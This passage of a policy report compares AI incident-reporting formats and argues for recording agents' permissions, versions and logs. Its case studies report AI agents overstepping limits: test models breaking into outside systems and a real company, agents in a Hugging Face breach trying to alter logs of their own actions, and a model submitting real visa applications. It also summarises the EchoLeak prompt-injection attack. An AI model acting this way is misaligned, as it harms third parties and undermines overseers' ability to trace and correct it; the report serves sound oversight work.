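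The remaining four criteria cover how the system is built. One is a free-text field for the system's name and version. The other three are tick boxes, each with space for a short explanation, that record whether the incident was linked to the training data, the AI model, or the interaction of several AI systems. There is no field for the scaffold, the tools, the agent's permissions or the instructions it had received.

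In the earlier example of the two shops, the first shop's search tool reads from an outdated catalogue. The training data and the model are not at fault and only one AI system is involved, so the shop would leave all three boxes empty. Its engineers know exactly what went wrong, but they would have to put it in the general description, where no program could reliably find it.

The form works a little better for the other shop, whose agent pays without asking. The OECD's scale of autonomy runs from "no-action autonomy", where the system only supports a human, to "high-action autonomy", where the human is out of the loop. This agent would be at the top because it has no approval button. But the scale gives the whole system a single value, its maximum level of autonomy. An agent that asks before any payment over $20 and one that never asks could both get the highest value, although the shop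 could lose far more money with the second.

Some of this lack of detail is justified, because a customer can't know what scaffold a shop uses and a form full of technical questions would put her off. Perset and colleagues accept that regulators may want further guidelines to obtain causes and mitigations from "specific actors with privileged access". Still, 22 of the 29 fields are already optional, and the form already covers training data, which a customer knows nothing about either. A few more optional fields would not have burdened her, and the shop and the developer could have used them to record what they know.

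The list also lacks a harm type for some control incidents. If an agent opens files its operator had placed off limits but changes nothing, the reporter still has to select a harm type and can only choose "other". The field for breadth of deployment starts at "pilot project", so it has no option for a model that is still being tested, as the models that broke into Hugging Face were.

### ETSI's translation into a data format

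The OECD's paper lists fields and answers, which a programmer still has to turn into files. ETSI's *AI Common Incident Expression (AICIE) Common Container* (2026) puts them into JSON, a text format that programs commonly use to exchange data. It has one field for each of the OECD's 29 criteria and a 30th for the version of the specification. Eight fields are mandatory, namely the OECD's seven and the version field.

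The OECD's list already includes the date of first known occurrence, which would stop the shop from using the day of the refund. ETSI made one clear improvement by adding that the date should be in Coordinated Universal Time. For the water filters, the customer's 3 March and the developer's 4 March would both become 4 March. The three records would then agree if the customer, the shop and the developer all filled in the field, which remains optional.

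Other parts of the translation lose information. In a hypothetical case, a city uses an AI system to write emergency messages during a flood. The system writes a message directing 3,000 residents onto a road that is under water, and a tired official approves it. People lose their cars and suffer injuries. A clerk records the event using the OECD's criteria, then converts the record to ETSI's schema.

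| Field | OECD record | Record that fits ETSI's schema |
|---|---|---|
| Relation to the incident | Contributing factor; human error | Only one of the two |
| Severity | Disaster | Serious incident |
| Harm type | Physical; economic/property | Only one of the two |
| Quantification of harm | Injury; economic losses; number of affected stakeholders | "Injury" or "economic losses", with no number |
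| Affected stakeholders | General public; children | Only one of the two |
| Task of the AI system | Content generation | Blank |

ETSI's list of severities includes "incident" twice and omits "disaster", which looks like a typing mistake. Its list of tasks omits "content generation", although that is the main task of most language models. ETSI also uses the single word "quantification" in place of "number of affected stakeholders", so selecting it would not record a number.

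A few changes are harder to notice because the new wording looks plausible. Where the OECD's AI principles have "inclusive growth", which is about sharing economic gains, ETSI has "inclusivity". The OECD also has a field for *use* of an AI system in an unintended or wrongful way. ETSI calls its version "intentionality" and describes it as how the *incident* was linked to the system "in an unintended or wrongful way". A reader of the OECD's field would think of a user who misused a chatbot, while a reader of ETSI's might think of a chatbot that malfunctioned.

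ETSI also split the OECD's harm type "public interest/critical infrastructure" into two. This is more precise, but a program that converts old OECD records has no basis for choosing between them.

ETSI probably did not intend most of these losses. An annex to the same document reprints the OECD's table, and ETSI says it removed only the references.

### Two versions of one standard

The restriction to one value comes from a conflict within ETSI's specification. The text lets a reporter choose "one or more" harm types and also write in an answer, but the schema in the annex allows only a single string from a fixed list. If a reporter selected two harm types and wrote in "disaster", a program that followed the schema would reject the record, even though both had followed the standard.

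The same conflict affects the required submitter field. According to the text, it holds a name, affiliation, physical address, email address and stakeholder group. The schema permits only one of six phrases, such as "AI system user" or "affected stakeholder", so the field cannot hold a name or contact details. An authority that received the report would know that a user had sent it but could not reply.

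Some of the descriptions in the schema belong to other fields. ETSI gave the required field for supporting material the description of the developer field, "organisation(s) that developed and/or deployed" the product. A programmer who built a web form from the schema alone might ask for the company's name where the evidence should go. The field for steps to reproduce the incident has the description for actions taken in response. The last item on the list of critical infrastructure is spelled "national defence" in the text and "national defense" in the schema. A program would treat the two spellings as different answers, which a short code for each value would have prevented.

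The schema as printed is not valid JSON, so software cannot load it. Commas are missing between values, two lists lack closing quotation marks at their ends, one field name has an extra letter, and the fields that combine a tick box with an explanation use a construction that JSON does not have. Implementers have to repair the file themselves, and they could do so differently. For the tick-box fields, one might store only "true" and another only the explanation. ETSI marks the annex containing the schema as normative, meaning it is a binding part of the specification.

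These faults, in version 1.1.1 of March 2026, are easy to correct. A JSON checker would have found the punctuation errors, and a dozen sample records would have exposed the missing values and the conflicts with the text. A standards body that publishes a schema should probably publish both the working file and the samples. The problems ETSI copied from the OECD would be harder to correct. The system name is optional, and there is no identifier and no field for scaffolds and tools. ETSI allows other "containers" of fields alongside this one, so it could add the missing fields without changing the common list.

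### The draft ISO standard

The OECD presented its framework to the ISO/IEC committee on AI in spring 2025 and asked for an international standard based on it. The committee agreed, and the project began that July. The working draft had grown from 29 elements to 36 by May 2026, when Garris described it. The elements fall into five groups: administrative information, incident information, AI system information, incident analysis and "other". Incident information, which describes the harm, is the largest group.

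The project's scope has changed as well as its size. *Common reporting framework for AI incidents*, the original proposal notice from the British standards body BSI, limits the project to incidents "that have occurred". The working draft's definition also includes near misses and events that can result in harm. This brings the project back towards the OECD's framework, in which "hazard" is one of the severities. The committee also replaced "common reporting framework" in the title with "data elements", which fits a document that lets others decide who reports and when.

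The committee's guiding principle is backward compatibility with the OECD framework. If the draft keeps all 29 OECD criteria as separate elements, only seven of its 36 elements are new. Compatibility lets the committee add optional elements freely but makes it difficult to require more than the OECD does. A record can satisfy the OECD's rules without a date or a system name, and it would no longer be acceptable if ISO made either mandatory.

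Garris intends the standard to complement other reporting systems. His team has compared it with the US forms for medical devices and unsafe consumer products, the EU's rules on medical devices, a catalogue of software vulnerabilities, the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53. In principle, a hospital could report a faulty AI scanner on the usual device form and use the ISO elements to describe the AI in it. This division is sensible because device regulators already know how to record an injury. But it relies most on the description of the AI system, which is the weakest part of the list that ISO inherited.

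The standard also covers only what Garris calls "harm-related incidents", as opposed to the "emerging AI incident types" discussed at the May workshop. It would cover an incident in which an agent crosses its operator's limits if harm could have resulted, but the largest group of elements would be mostly irrelevant to such an incident.

ISO's *Data elements for reporting AI system incidents* was still at stage 20.00, the working-draft stage, in June 2026, according to the ISO catalogue. It has to go through a committee draft, a draft international standard and a final draft before publication. The target publication date is 19 October 2027.

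### The EU's template for high-risk systems

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. In *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), the European Commission invited comments on a draft form until November of that year and said it aimed to align with the OECD's framework.

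The draft form, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act*, is much better than the OECD's list at following an incident over time. It has fields for:

- the start and end of the incident
- the date and time of detection
- the date on which the company realised that it had to report
- the date of the report, and the expected date of the next one
- whether the report is initial, a follow-up or final

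With these fields, a regulator could distinguish a failure of monitoring, such as the two months in which Anthropic did not know about its model's false homicide tip, from a decision to wait after discovery. A provider could also revise an early theory about the cause, as OpenAI's investigators had to do after the Hugging Face breach, without presenting the first version as settled. The template has fields for the authority's reference number and for reports already made under other laws, which give a reader some chance of linking the records of one event. It has no field for the date when the provider told the people affected.

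The Commission apparently adapted the section on the AI system from a form for medical devices. It has fields for a serial number, a batch number, a catalogue number and a firmware version, and one of the date fields refers to the "manufacturer", though the AI Act's term is "provider". Serial and batch numbers are useful for an AI scanner in a hospital, but a recruitment agent that runs in a data centre has neither.

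The "Model" field is likely to cause problems. It is next to the catalogue number, where a device maker would enter a product name such as "X200", but an AI company would naturally enter the name of a language model. The field would then contain both language model names and the product names of scanners. An analyst who searched it for every incident involving one language model would find only some of them, and software would raise no error. A scaffold or tool can be recorded only in the description of the system and its intended purpose, and the template has no field for instructions, permissions or activity logs.

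Converting a completed EU report into an OECD record is a fair test of the alignment the Commission wants. Four of the seven mandatory OECD fields carry over easily: the description, the submitter, the harm type and the severity (which is "serious incident" by definition). For the fifth, the system's relation to the incident, a person would have to read the provider's account of "likely causality" and choose a code. The EU template has no equivalent for the other two, the title and the supporting material, so even a complete EU report would produce an incomplete OECD record.

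Converting an OECD record to the EU template can lose the distinction between death and injury. The AI Act sets a shorter deadline for reporting a death, and the EU template lists "death" separately from "harm to a person's health", but the OECD's harm types class both as "physical". An authority could tell them apart only if the reporter had also filled in the optional field on the quantity of harm.

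Companies were to start using the template in August 2026, but an amendment to the AI Act postponed the duties for high-risk systems. According to Forkast, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses such as those in Annex III of the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products under Annex I. Forkast gives no separate date for Article 73. However, according to a Council of the EU paper on the proposed amendment, Article 6, which determines what counts as high-risk, would not apply in the meantime. If so, there are no high-risk systems for Article 73 to cover yet.

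The delay could help bring about a common format. ISO's target date falls about six weeks before the first of the EU's new dates, so the Commission could in principle revise its template to match the ISO elements, though it would have to work from the drafts. The delay also gives governments time to decide who receives the reports. The template's first field is the name of the receiving authority, and Forkast reports that only nine of the 27 member states had fully designated their authorities by June 2026.

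Developers of the largest models use a different form. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* dates it to 4 November 2025 and connects it to Article 55 of the Act, which applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk. If a recruitment agent built on such a model failed, the employer's software supplier could report the failure in the EU on one template and the model's developer could report it on the other. Without a shared identifier, the two authorities would have to work out for themselves that both reports described the same failure.

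### State laws in California and New York

American state laws require far less. California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, requires a report of a critical safety incident to give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident was associated with internal use of a model. New York's RAISE Act also requires the date, the reasons and a short statement. Neither law requires a code for the harm, the model's version or a description of its tools.

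A short report is reasonable when a company has only 24 hours to warn of an imminent danger. The company may not know the cause yet, and it shouldn't spend that time choosing among fifteen kinds of critical infrastructure. But if ten companies each send a paragraph of prose, an official cannot later sort the reports by cause or by type of agent, and the law sets no structure for a fuller report after the investigation.

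California's field for internal use is nonetheless worth having, and the OECD's list has no equivalent. Companies run their newest models on their own work for weeks or months before release, and some of the most worrying control incidents have happened during this internal use.

### Harm, system, cause and evidence compared

The research center CSET published a set of key components for incident reports in January 2025. It meant them to serve mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting, a mixture it had earlier argued for. Using the same components for all three would let an analyst compare a citizen's complaint with a company's mandatory report.

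*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by many of the researchers who later built FLARE-AI, proposes a report for AI *flaws*, meaning faults that someone can demonstrate, whether or not they have hurt anyone. The report has fields for the system's version, a session identifier, other software or hardware involved, and the policy the behaviour violated. For a hazard, the reporter can attach the material needed to reproduce it and a statistical argument about how often it occurs. ETSI reprinted these fields in the same annex as the OECD's table, but ETSI's common container follows the OECD.

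| Format | Harm | System | Cause | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD framework | Type and severity required; quantity, people and rights optional | Name, version, task and autonomy, all optional | Relation to incident required; tick boxes for data, model and several systems | Supporting material required; steps to reproduce optional |
| ETSI container | As OECD, without "disaster" or the number affected | As OECD, without "content generation" | As OECD, but the schema allows one value | Link to material required |
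| ISO draft, May 2026 | Largest of five groups | A group of its own | A group for incident analysis | At least the OECD's fields, if fully compatible |
| EU template, Article 73 | Legal category; estimated number of users affected | Registration number, name, purpose, software version, serial number | Free text, first provisional and then final | No field |
| California's SB 53 | Reasons the event qualifies | Whether a model was in internal use | Short statement | No field |
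| AI flaw report | Type, severity and account of any harm | Versions, session, other software involved | Policy violated | Material to reproduce the fault; statistical argument |

The flaw report comes closest to what an engineer needs. Its field for other software could hold the name and version of a scaffold, and the developer could use the session identifier to find the right activity log. The format suits a researcher who has tested a chatbot and saved the results. The customer with the water filters could not complete most of it, and neither could a family wrongly accused of fraud.

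The EU template has the opposite gap. Its final report includes the provider's view of the root cause, but no attachment that would let the authority check it. The authority can presumably demand supporting documents later, but anyone who had only the records, such as a researcher looking for a pattern across several countries, would be relying on each provider's explanation of its own failure.

None of the forms in the table has a separate field for what the agent was permitted to do, although this can affect even how an incident is classified. At NIST's workshop in May 2026, McGregor argued that misuse of a hosted model becomes a security incident when the model was not supposed to serve the request. By that test, if a user persuades a chatbot to write malicious software, the classification depends on whether the operator had forbidden it. The same output would be a security incident at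 one company and ordinary use at another. An analyst with an OECD record of each could not tell why the two companies had classified them differently.

### Gaps that NIST has identified

More than 400 people took part in that workshop, and NIST published the findings in November as Internal Report 8621. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which announced the report, classes both attacks on AI systems and harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions as "SI" (super intelligence) incidents.

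NIST's list of future work suggests what existing resources lack. The agency wants to update its guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents and explore new resources to help model developers prepare. It also lists monitoring and collecting evidence, sharing information about incidents, and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users.

Several of these gaps would limit even a perfect schema. A field for the activity log is useless if the shop never kept a log, or if the developer has it and isn't contractually required to share it. For the filters, someone would have to decide in advance whether the shop or the developer keeps the record of tool calls, and for how long.

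NIST's plan at the time of the workshop could also produce more than one format. *AI Incident Management*, the agency's slides from that day, divides the work into one stream on cyberattacks against AI and another on misuse and malfunction, especially where they threaten national security or public safety. A prompt injection attack that causes an unwanted purchase belongs to both. McGregor had listed "Common Data Fields" among his next steps for the agency, and agreeing on those fields before the two streams write separate guidance would take much less work than building a tool to translate between their formats afterwards.

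## Describing the system that failed

The common data fields have to cover the AI system itself, and most existing formats have fields for its name and version. That works for a product shipped in identical copies, but an agent is a changing assembly of a model, instructions, a scaffold, memory, tools and permissions, and different firms often run the parts. NIST, NSA and CISA note in their October 2026 guidance that some agent systems also contain several sub-agents, with more software to coordinate them.

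Suppose the shop in the water-filter example runs "Shopping assistant 3.2" for a week. On Monday the AI developer updates the model. On Tuesday a shop employee adds an instruction for the assistant to mention bulk discounts. On Wednesday the payment company raises its limit for purchases without a confirmation code. On Thursday the assistant stores a note that the customer likes to stock up. On Friday it buys twelve filters. Any of the four changes may have contributed to the purchase, but the product is still called "Shopping assistant 3.2", and the shop's engineers may know about only one of the changes.

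### Three groups of causes

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* proposes sorting the possible causes of an incident into three groups and describes what information would reveal each cause. The approach borrows from a scheme that aviation investigators use, which runs from an airline's organisation down to the pilot's unsafe act.

*System factors* are the parts of an agent that stay the same from one use to the next. They are the training and feedback data, the learning methods, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the scaffold. A single fault in one of them can cause many incidents of the same kind. In May 2025, after a change to its system prompt, xAI's chatbot Grok brought up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

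*Contextual factors* are the task, tools and information available in a particular use of the system. The paper's example is a support agent that looks up a customer's past orders before giving advice. When the order service limits the number of requests, the agent can't retrieve the orders and gives generic advice.

*Cognitive errors* come last in the chain, closest to the harm. The paper divides them into failures of observation, understanding, decision-making and action. It describes them as observable flaws in behaviour and doesn't assume that an agent thinks as a person does. In the case of the filters, the agent might have:

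- overlooked the number in the customer's request (observation)
- taken "two" to mean two packs of six (understanding)
- noticed that twelve cost less per filter and preferred the bargain (decision-making)
- entered 12 in the quantity box by mistake (action)

The customer gets the same parcel in all four cases. To tell them apart, someone needs to see what happened inside the agent. The paper lists 18 kinds of information that could help, which fall into a few groups.

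| Information | Causes it can reveal |
|---|---|
| System prompts; logs of the scaffold's components | System |
| User prompts; outside information such as web pages | Contextual |
| The model's written reasoning; its responses and actions; times and identifiers | All three |
| System documentation, change logs and other system artefacts | System |
| Settings; access to the model itself | All three, mainly by re-running the incident |
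| Seven kinds of information about tools, including versions, permissions and errors | Contextual |

Only the third and fifth rows can reveal a cognitive error. The third consists entirely of activity logs, so if nobody kept them, an investigator can only try to reproduce the error. This may not work, because a model can answer the same request differently each time. For example, if the agent buys two filters on the second attempt, it may still have misunderstood the customer on the first.

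I would question why the table doesn't link user prompts to cognitive errors, since nobody could tell that the agent misread "two" without seeing what the customer wrote.

The paper tests its scheme on only one case, using public information rather than complete logs. The case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Public information shows that Copilot's scaffold failed to filter the email, but not whether the model mistook the hidden text for a user's request or recognised it as malicious and obeyed anyway. These two failures need different fixes, so the case is good evidence that public accounts are insufficient. It is weaker evidence that the proposed information would be sufficient, and the paper warns that a model's written reasoning doesn't always match the reasoning that produced its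 actions.

The paper also separates what belongs in an incident report from what companies should keep and show investigators on request.

| | In the report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| **Activity log** | A redacted version, or the parts that aren't sensitive | Full inputs and outputs of the model and every other component |
| **System** | Exact model and system versions; public documentation; settings that aren't sensitive | Training details; a log of changes to the model and scaffold |
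| **Tools** | Name and version; what the tool lets the agent do; what access it requires | What the agent did with it; whose credentials it used; errors; the tool's state before, during and after |

The last entry could partly explain what went wrong in the filter case. If the shopping cart held two packs of six, the agent probably misunderstood the packaging, but if it held twelve single filters, the agent made a different kind of mistake. A regulator who received only the left-hand column would know that the agent had a payment tool but not what was in the cart.

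### Why a model's name may not identify what ran

The paper asks for the "exact" model version, which can be hard to supply because developers often let customers call a model by a general name that points to the newest version. A shop could use the same name for a year while the model behind it changed several times. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and the new version was excessively flattering. A record that listed the model only as "GPT-4o" would not show whether the incident came before or after the update.

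Some models have no public version. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. One, from January 2026, involved "an early version of Claude Opus 4.6". An outsider can't tell how similar that version was to the Opus 4.6 that customers later used.

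The same model can also run with different protections. In all four cases, Anthropic had left out the cybersecurity safeguards that come with its released models, which is standard in such tests. The AI Incident Database's *Claude* page includes one of these cases, Incident 1627, in which Claude Opus 4.7 reportedly broke into a real company whose web address matched that of a fictional target. The database lists the implicated system as "Claude" and gives the version in the incident's title. A business using Opus 4.7 would still need to know that the tested model lacked the safeguards that come with the released version.

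A useful model field would record the developer, the exact version, whether it was a released or test version, which safeguards were active, and the settings. A business that uses another company's model would need the developer's help to fill in most of these.

### Components and functions

An incident record can describe the rest of the system in two ways. A *component description* lists the parts, such as the model, the scaffold and each tool. A *functional description* records what the system could read, change, spend and remember, and who could stop it. The table applies both to three invented incidents.

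| Incident | Components | Functions |
|---|---|---|
| An insurer's **chatbot** wrongly tells a customer that her policy covers flood damage | Model, system prompt, search index of policy documents | Could read policies and her file; could change and spend nothing; remembered the conversation; no employee checked answers |
| A **multi-agent coding system** deletes a company's customer database | Coordinating agent, models from two developers, a varying number of sub-agents, shell, code repository | Could read and delete live customer data; could spend $500 on computing; agents shared notes; no person had to approve a deletion |
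| A **warehouse robot** injures a worker's hand | Vision model, planning model, motor controller, gripper, sensors | Could see 5 metres; could lift 20 kilograms; kept a map of the building; a worker could stop it with a button |

For the chatbot, the component description is more useful. The functional description is almost the same as for any other insurance chatbot, so it doesn't help explain why this one was wrong about floods. The cause could be an outdated policy document in the search index. The functional description stays correct if the insurer switches to another developer's model, but an investigator learns little from that.

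With the coding system, by contrast, a list of components is out of date almost at once, because the coordinating agent may create three sub-agents for one job and thirty for the next. If the company later replaces the whole group with a single agent, nothing on the old list will match the new system. The statement "could delete live customer data without approval" is true of both designs, and it is the fact that another company would most want to know.

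When several agents are involved, the record needs to describe the group as well as its members. Suppose one agent can read passwords but has no internet access, and another can use the internet but can't read passwords. Each looks safe by itself, but if they can pass information to each other, together they can send the passwords out over the internet. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend limiting communication between agents to intended channels, and a record could state which channels existed.

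The robot's record needs both descriptions. "Could change" must include physical force, speed and reach, preferably in standard units, and "who could stop it" must include how long the robot takes to stop. These fields would still make sense if the manufacturer replaced the planning model. But if a worn sensor in one robot caused the injury, the functional description would be the same for every robot in the warehouse. The manufacturer would need a serial number to find the faulty robot and a part number to find others with the same sensor.

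Functional descriptions hold up much better than component descriptions when architectures change, and they make it possible to compare unlike systems. Component descriptions are better for finding everyone who runs the same faulty part. A format needs both kinds of description to be useful for comparing incidents and for warning others.

Functional descriptions are less informative for tools that allow almost anything. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* mentions an agent with remote access to a user's computer that made unintended changes and left the machine unusable. A component list might include "shell", which a non-specialist would not understand, while an accurate functional description might be "could change any file on the computer". The functional description is clearer, but it would also be true of thousands of coding agents that never damaged anything, so the record would still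 need to include what the agent changed.

What an agent can do may also differ from what its operator intended. In the four hacking tests, Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a similar incident at the UK AI Security Institute, but there the testers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access. A component list would look much the same in both cases, showing a Claude model with its cyber safeguards off in a hacking test.

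| | Anthropic's four cases | UK AI Security Institute's case |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access the testers intended | None | Yes |
| Internet access the model had | Yes | Yes |

Checking the connection before the test would have prevented the incidents in the first column. For those in the second, the testers needed better limits on what the model could do online. The access field therefore needs at least two values, one for intended access and one for actual access. A third value, for what the operator told the agent, would help explain the agent's behaviour. The agents that broke into Hugging Face also gained access nobody had given them during the incident, and a record should list that separately from the access they had at the start.

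### Existing building blocks

Some of these fields can be adapted from several standards that software engineers and medical regulators were already using by 2026, though none of them was designed for AI incident records.

**Traces.** OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that gives programmers a common way to record what their software does. A *trace* is the record of one request as it passes through several programs, with a time for each step. The project's conventions for generative AI include standard names for the model requested, the model that responded, the agent, the tool and the conversation. In the filters case, a trace could show that the assistant called the search tool and then the payment tool, with no confirmation step between them.

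The separate fields for the requested and responding models are especially useful because the first might contain a general name and the second the exact version. A trace also has an identifier that programs can pass to one another. If the shop and the developer both stored the identifier, an analyst could link their records.

The conventions leave out the text of prompts and responses unless the operator chooses to include it, so a trace may show that the assistant bought something but not what the customer had asked for. Many companies also keep only a sample of their traces to save money, and the trace from 4 March might not be in the sample. In the versions published in 2025, the project still classed the AI conventions as in development, so field names could change.

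A software bill of materials lists the components of a program. Of the two main formats, CycloneDX added support for machine-learning models in 2023, and SPDX added profiles for AI and datasets in 2024. Both can record a model's name, version, supplier, training data and known limitations. They can also hold a *hash*, a short code computed from a file, which changes if anyone alters the file.

A hash of the model's weights would solve the naming problem for anyone who runs a model on their own machines, but the shop can't compute one because the weights are on the developer's servers. A bill of materials describes the product as it was built, so it would miss the note that the assistant stored on Thursday. The incident record could link to the bill of materials and list what had changed since the product was built.

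**Agent identifiers.** An identifier can refer to a product, one company's installation of it, or a single run. These are easy to confuse. A2A, a protocol Google introduced in 2025 for communication between agents, has each agent publish a "card" with its name, version, provider and skills. The card would identify the shop's assistant to another company's agent, but it would be the same for every customer's session. An incident record also needs an identifier for the run, so that people can find the right log.

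An outside website first has to find out who sent an agent. OpenAI has its ChatGPT agent cryptographically sign its web requests so that a website can verify where they came from. This works only if the developer sets it up. An agent that reaches the internet through a misconfigured test would probably have no signature, even though a website most needs to trace such visits.

**Unique Device Identification.** A 2013 US Food and Drug Administration rule requires medical devices to carry a two-part code. The first part identifies the manufacturer and the model or version of the device. The second identifies the particular item or batch, for example by a serial number. A hospital that reports a faulty pump can copy the code from its label, and an analyst can find other reports about the same version without guessing how each hospital spelled the device's name.

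The European version of this system has a rule for software updates that is relevant to agents. A manufacturer needs a new first part when a change, such as a new algorithm, affects performance, safety, intended use or the interpretation of data. A minor revision, such as a bug fix or security patch, changes only the second part. AI incident databases need a similar rule to decide when an updated product is still the same system, which the definition of a "variant" leaves open.

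The rule would be difficult to apply to an agent. The new model on Monday would clearly require a new first part. The sentence about bulk discounts looks like a minor revision, but it might have affected what the assistant bought. If every such edit required a new code, the shop could have hundreds of codes a year, and few of them would appear in more than one incident record. It may be better to reserve the first part for changes to the model, scaffold, tools and permissions, and use the second part for all other changes. The code would still not describe what the agent was permitted to do, so it could not replace a functional description, only accompany one.

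### Twenty visa applications

The Anthropic model that submitted visa applications to the US State Department is a good test case because the harm was small and most of the interesting facts are about the system. A State Department official said that nobody processed the applications and that the model did not compromise any of the department's systems (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September and contacted the department on 8 October.

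Cross (2026) writes in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* that the page with the practice form "failed to load, or was closed by the model", and that the model then went to the live site and submitted incomplete applications. Cross doesn't give a source for this detail. Here is how someone at Anthropic might have completed the OECD's seven mandatory fields and some of the optional ones, using only these public facts.

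| OECD field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title | Test model submitted visa applications to a live government website |
| Description | A model completing a practice form went to the real site and submitted 20 incomplete applications. None were processed. |
| Relation to the incident | Direct cause |
| Submitter | Developer of the AI system |
| Supporting material | Anthropic's published report |
| Severity | Hazard |
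| Harm type | Other |
| *Date of first known occurrence* | May 2026 |
| *Country* | United States |
| *System name and version* | Claude, non-frontier test model |
| *Developer or deployer* | Anthropic |
| *Linked to the AI model?* | Yes |
| *Level of autonomy* | High |

The severity is debatable. The White House's task force spoke of "unauthorized and fraudulent use" of government systems, and Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) said the cases it had found had "minimal real-world impact". Someone who followed the task force might have chosen "incident". The next table describes the same event by function, with "Not reported" where neither Curi and colleagues nor Cross gives the information.

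| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What was the system asked to do? | Complete a practice version of a government form |
| Was it in use or being tested? | Being tested by its developer |
| What could it read? | The practice form and live websites |
| What could it change? | It could submit forms on public websites |
| What could it spend? | Not reported |
| What could it remember between runs? | Not reported |
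| What limits had the operator set? | Not reported |
| Whose identity did it use? | Not reported |
| Who could have stopped it? | Not reported; Anthropic found out in late September |
| What happened just before it crossed the limit? | The practice page failed to load, or the model closed it |
| What did the operator change afterwards? | It cut off live web access during internal evaluations |

An outsider who read only the OECD record would learn who was responsible, roughly when the incident began and that a real website was involved. The practice form appears only in the free-text description. Another company could not easily tell from this record whether it was at risk, since it doesn't use Anthropic's test model. It would learn from the functional record that any agent with a practice task and access to the real website could do the same, and its engineers could check that in an afternoon.

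The functional record also makes it easier to find related incidents. The false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police involved a different task, but it too came from a test in which a model could read live web pages and submit forms. An analyst who searched for those two abilities would find both events. A search on the OECD fields would also find both, along with many incidents at Anthropic that had nothing to do with web forms.

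*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut live web access for internal evaluations. This change is visible only in a description of what the system can do. No component failed and was replaced, so someone comparing lists of components from before and after might see no difference, even though the system had lost an important ability.

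Five of the eleven answers are wholly or partly "not reported". A long form with many blanks can discourage people from completing it. However, each blank identifies a specific question that a regulator could ask Anthropic, such as what names the model used on the applications. In the OECD record, all the mandatory fields are filled in, so the gaps are harder to notice.

Neither record explains why there were 19 applications in August and only one in May. Anthropic may have run the test more often. It may also have changed the model, the practice page or the instructions. To find out, an analyst needs the number of runs in each month and the versions of the components. Nineteen applications in twenty runs would suggest that something was badly wrong with the test, while nineteen in a million would suggest a rare error.

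Cross's two versions of what happened to the practice page matter for the same reason. If the page failed to load, the first cause was a contextual factor, and a more reliable page might have prevented the incident. If the model closed a working page and went looking for the real one, the cause was closer to a cognitive error. Anthropic's activity logs might settle the question, but outsiders can't see them. The company says it withheld details and the organisations' names partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

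### Keeping the logs

An incident record can refer to logs only if someone kept them. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* reported in 2025 that Anthropic stored customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Some approved business customers of OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements under which the companies stored nothing by default. The paper recommends keeping complete logs for an initial period, and for longer if an investigation becomes necessary.

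With a 30-day limit, the log of the filter purchase on 4 March would be gone by 3 April. The two-year period might not apply, because the agent made the mistake and the customer broke no policy. The paper also suggests keeping logs longer for agents that take riskier actions, such as making purchases from a user's account. The log of the filter purchase would then still exist even if nobody complained until May.

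Anthropic's own investigations show that an incident can be discovered months after it happens. The company found the four hacking incidents by searching stored transcripts of its tests. The first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three of them. In August 2026, while collecting material for METR, the company noticed a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained the fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the review found no further cases as serious. If Anthropic had deleted its test transcripts after 30 days, it could not have found the January incident in August, or the May visa application in late September.

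NIST, NSA and CISA recommend ten practices, the fifth of which is "Collect, Retain, and Analyze Evidence". Several of the others would create evidence for a functional description before anything went wrong. The agencies advise operators to give each agent only the access it needs, write down its task and limits, restrict its network access to a list of approved addresses where possible, and route that traffic through a monitored gateway. An operator that did all this could copy most of the intended permissions into an incident record and use the gateway's log to show what the agent had actually reached.

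They recommend using infrastructure only once where possible, so that an agent can't leave anything behind for later agents. This could make evidence harder to keep, because any logs stored on a machine disappear when the operator discards it. The operator would have to copy the logs elsewhere first, preferably to a place the agent can't reach, since the agents in the Hugging Face breach tried to alter the logs of their own actions.

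The practices are voluntary. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recommends that reporting laws specify which data the developers of the most advanced models must preserve. It also recommends requiring "more reliable agent attribution", meaning better ways to connect an action to the agent responsible. Better attribution was clearly needed in the Hugging Face breach, where the victim found the intrusion several days before OpenAI realised that its own agents were behind it. The State Department apparently did not learn that an AI model had sent the visa applications until Anthropic told it months later.

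Attribution and log preservation depend on each other. If a website records an agent's identifier but the developer has deleted the matching log, the website's operator can learn who was responsible but little else. If the developer kept the log but the website didn't record an identifier, someone may have to search hundreds of millions of transcripts to find the right one.

The format's "activity log" field should therefore state who holds the log, which identifier locates it, what period and components it covers, and when the holder will delete it. In the filter case, the shop might hold the instructions and the contents of the cart, the developer might hold the model's inputs and outputs, and the payment company might hold the record of the charge. The field has to allow all three logs, each with its own deletion date, so that an investigator knows which company to contact first.

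## Coding causes and harms so that reporters agree

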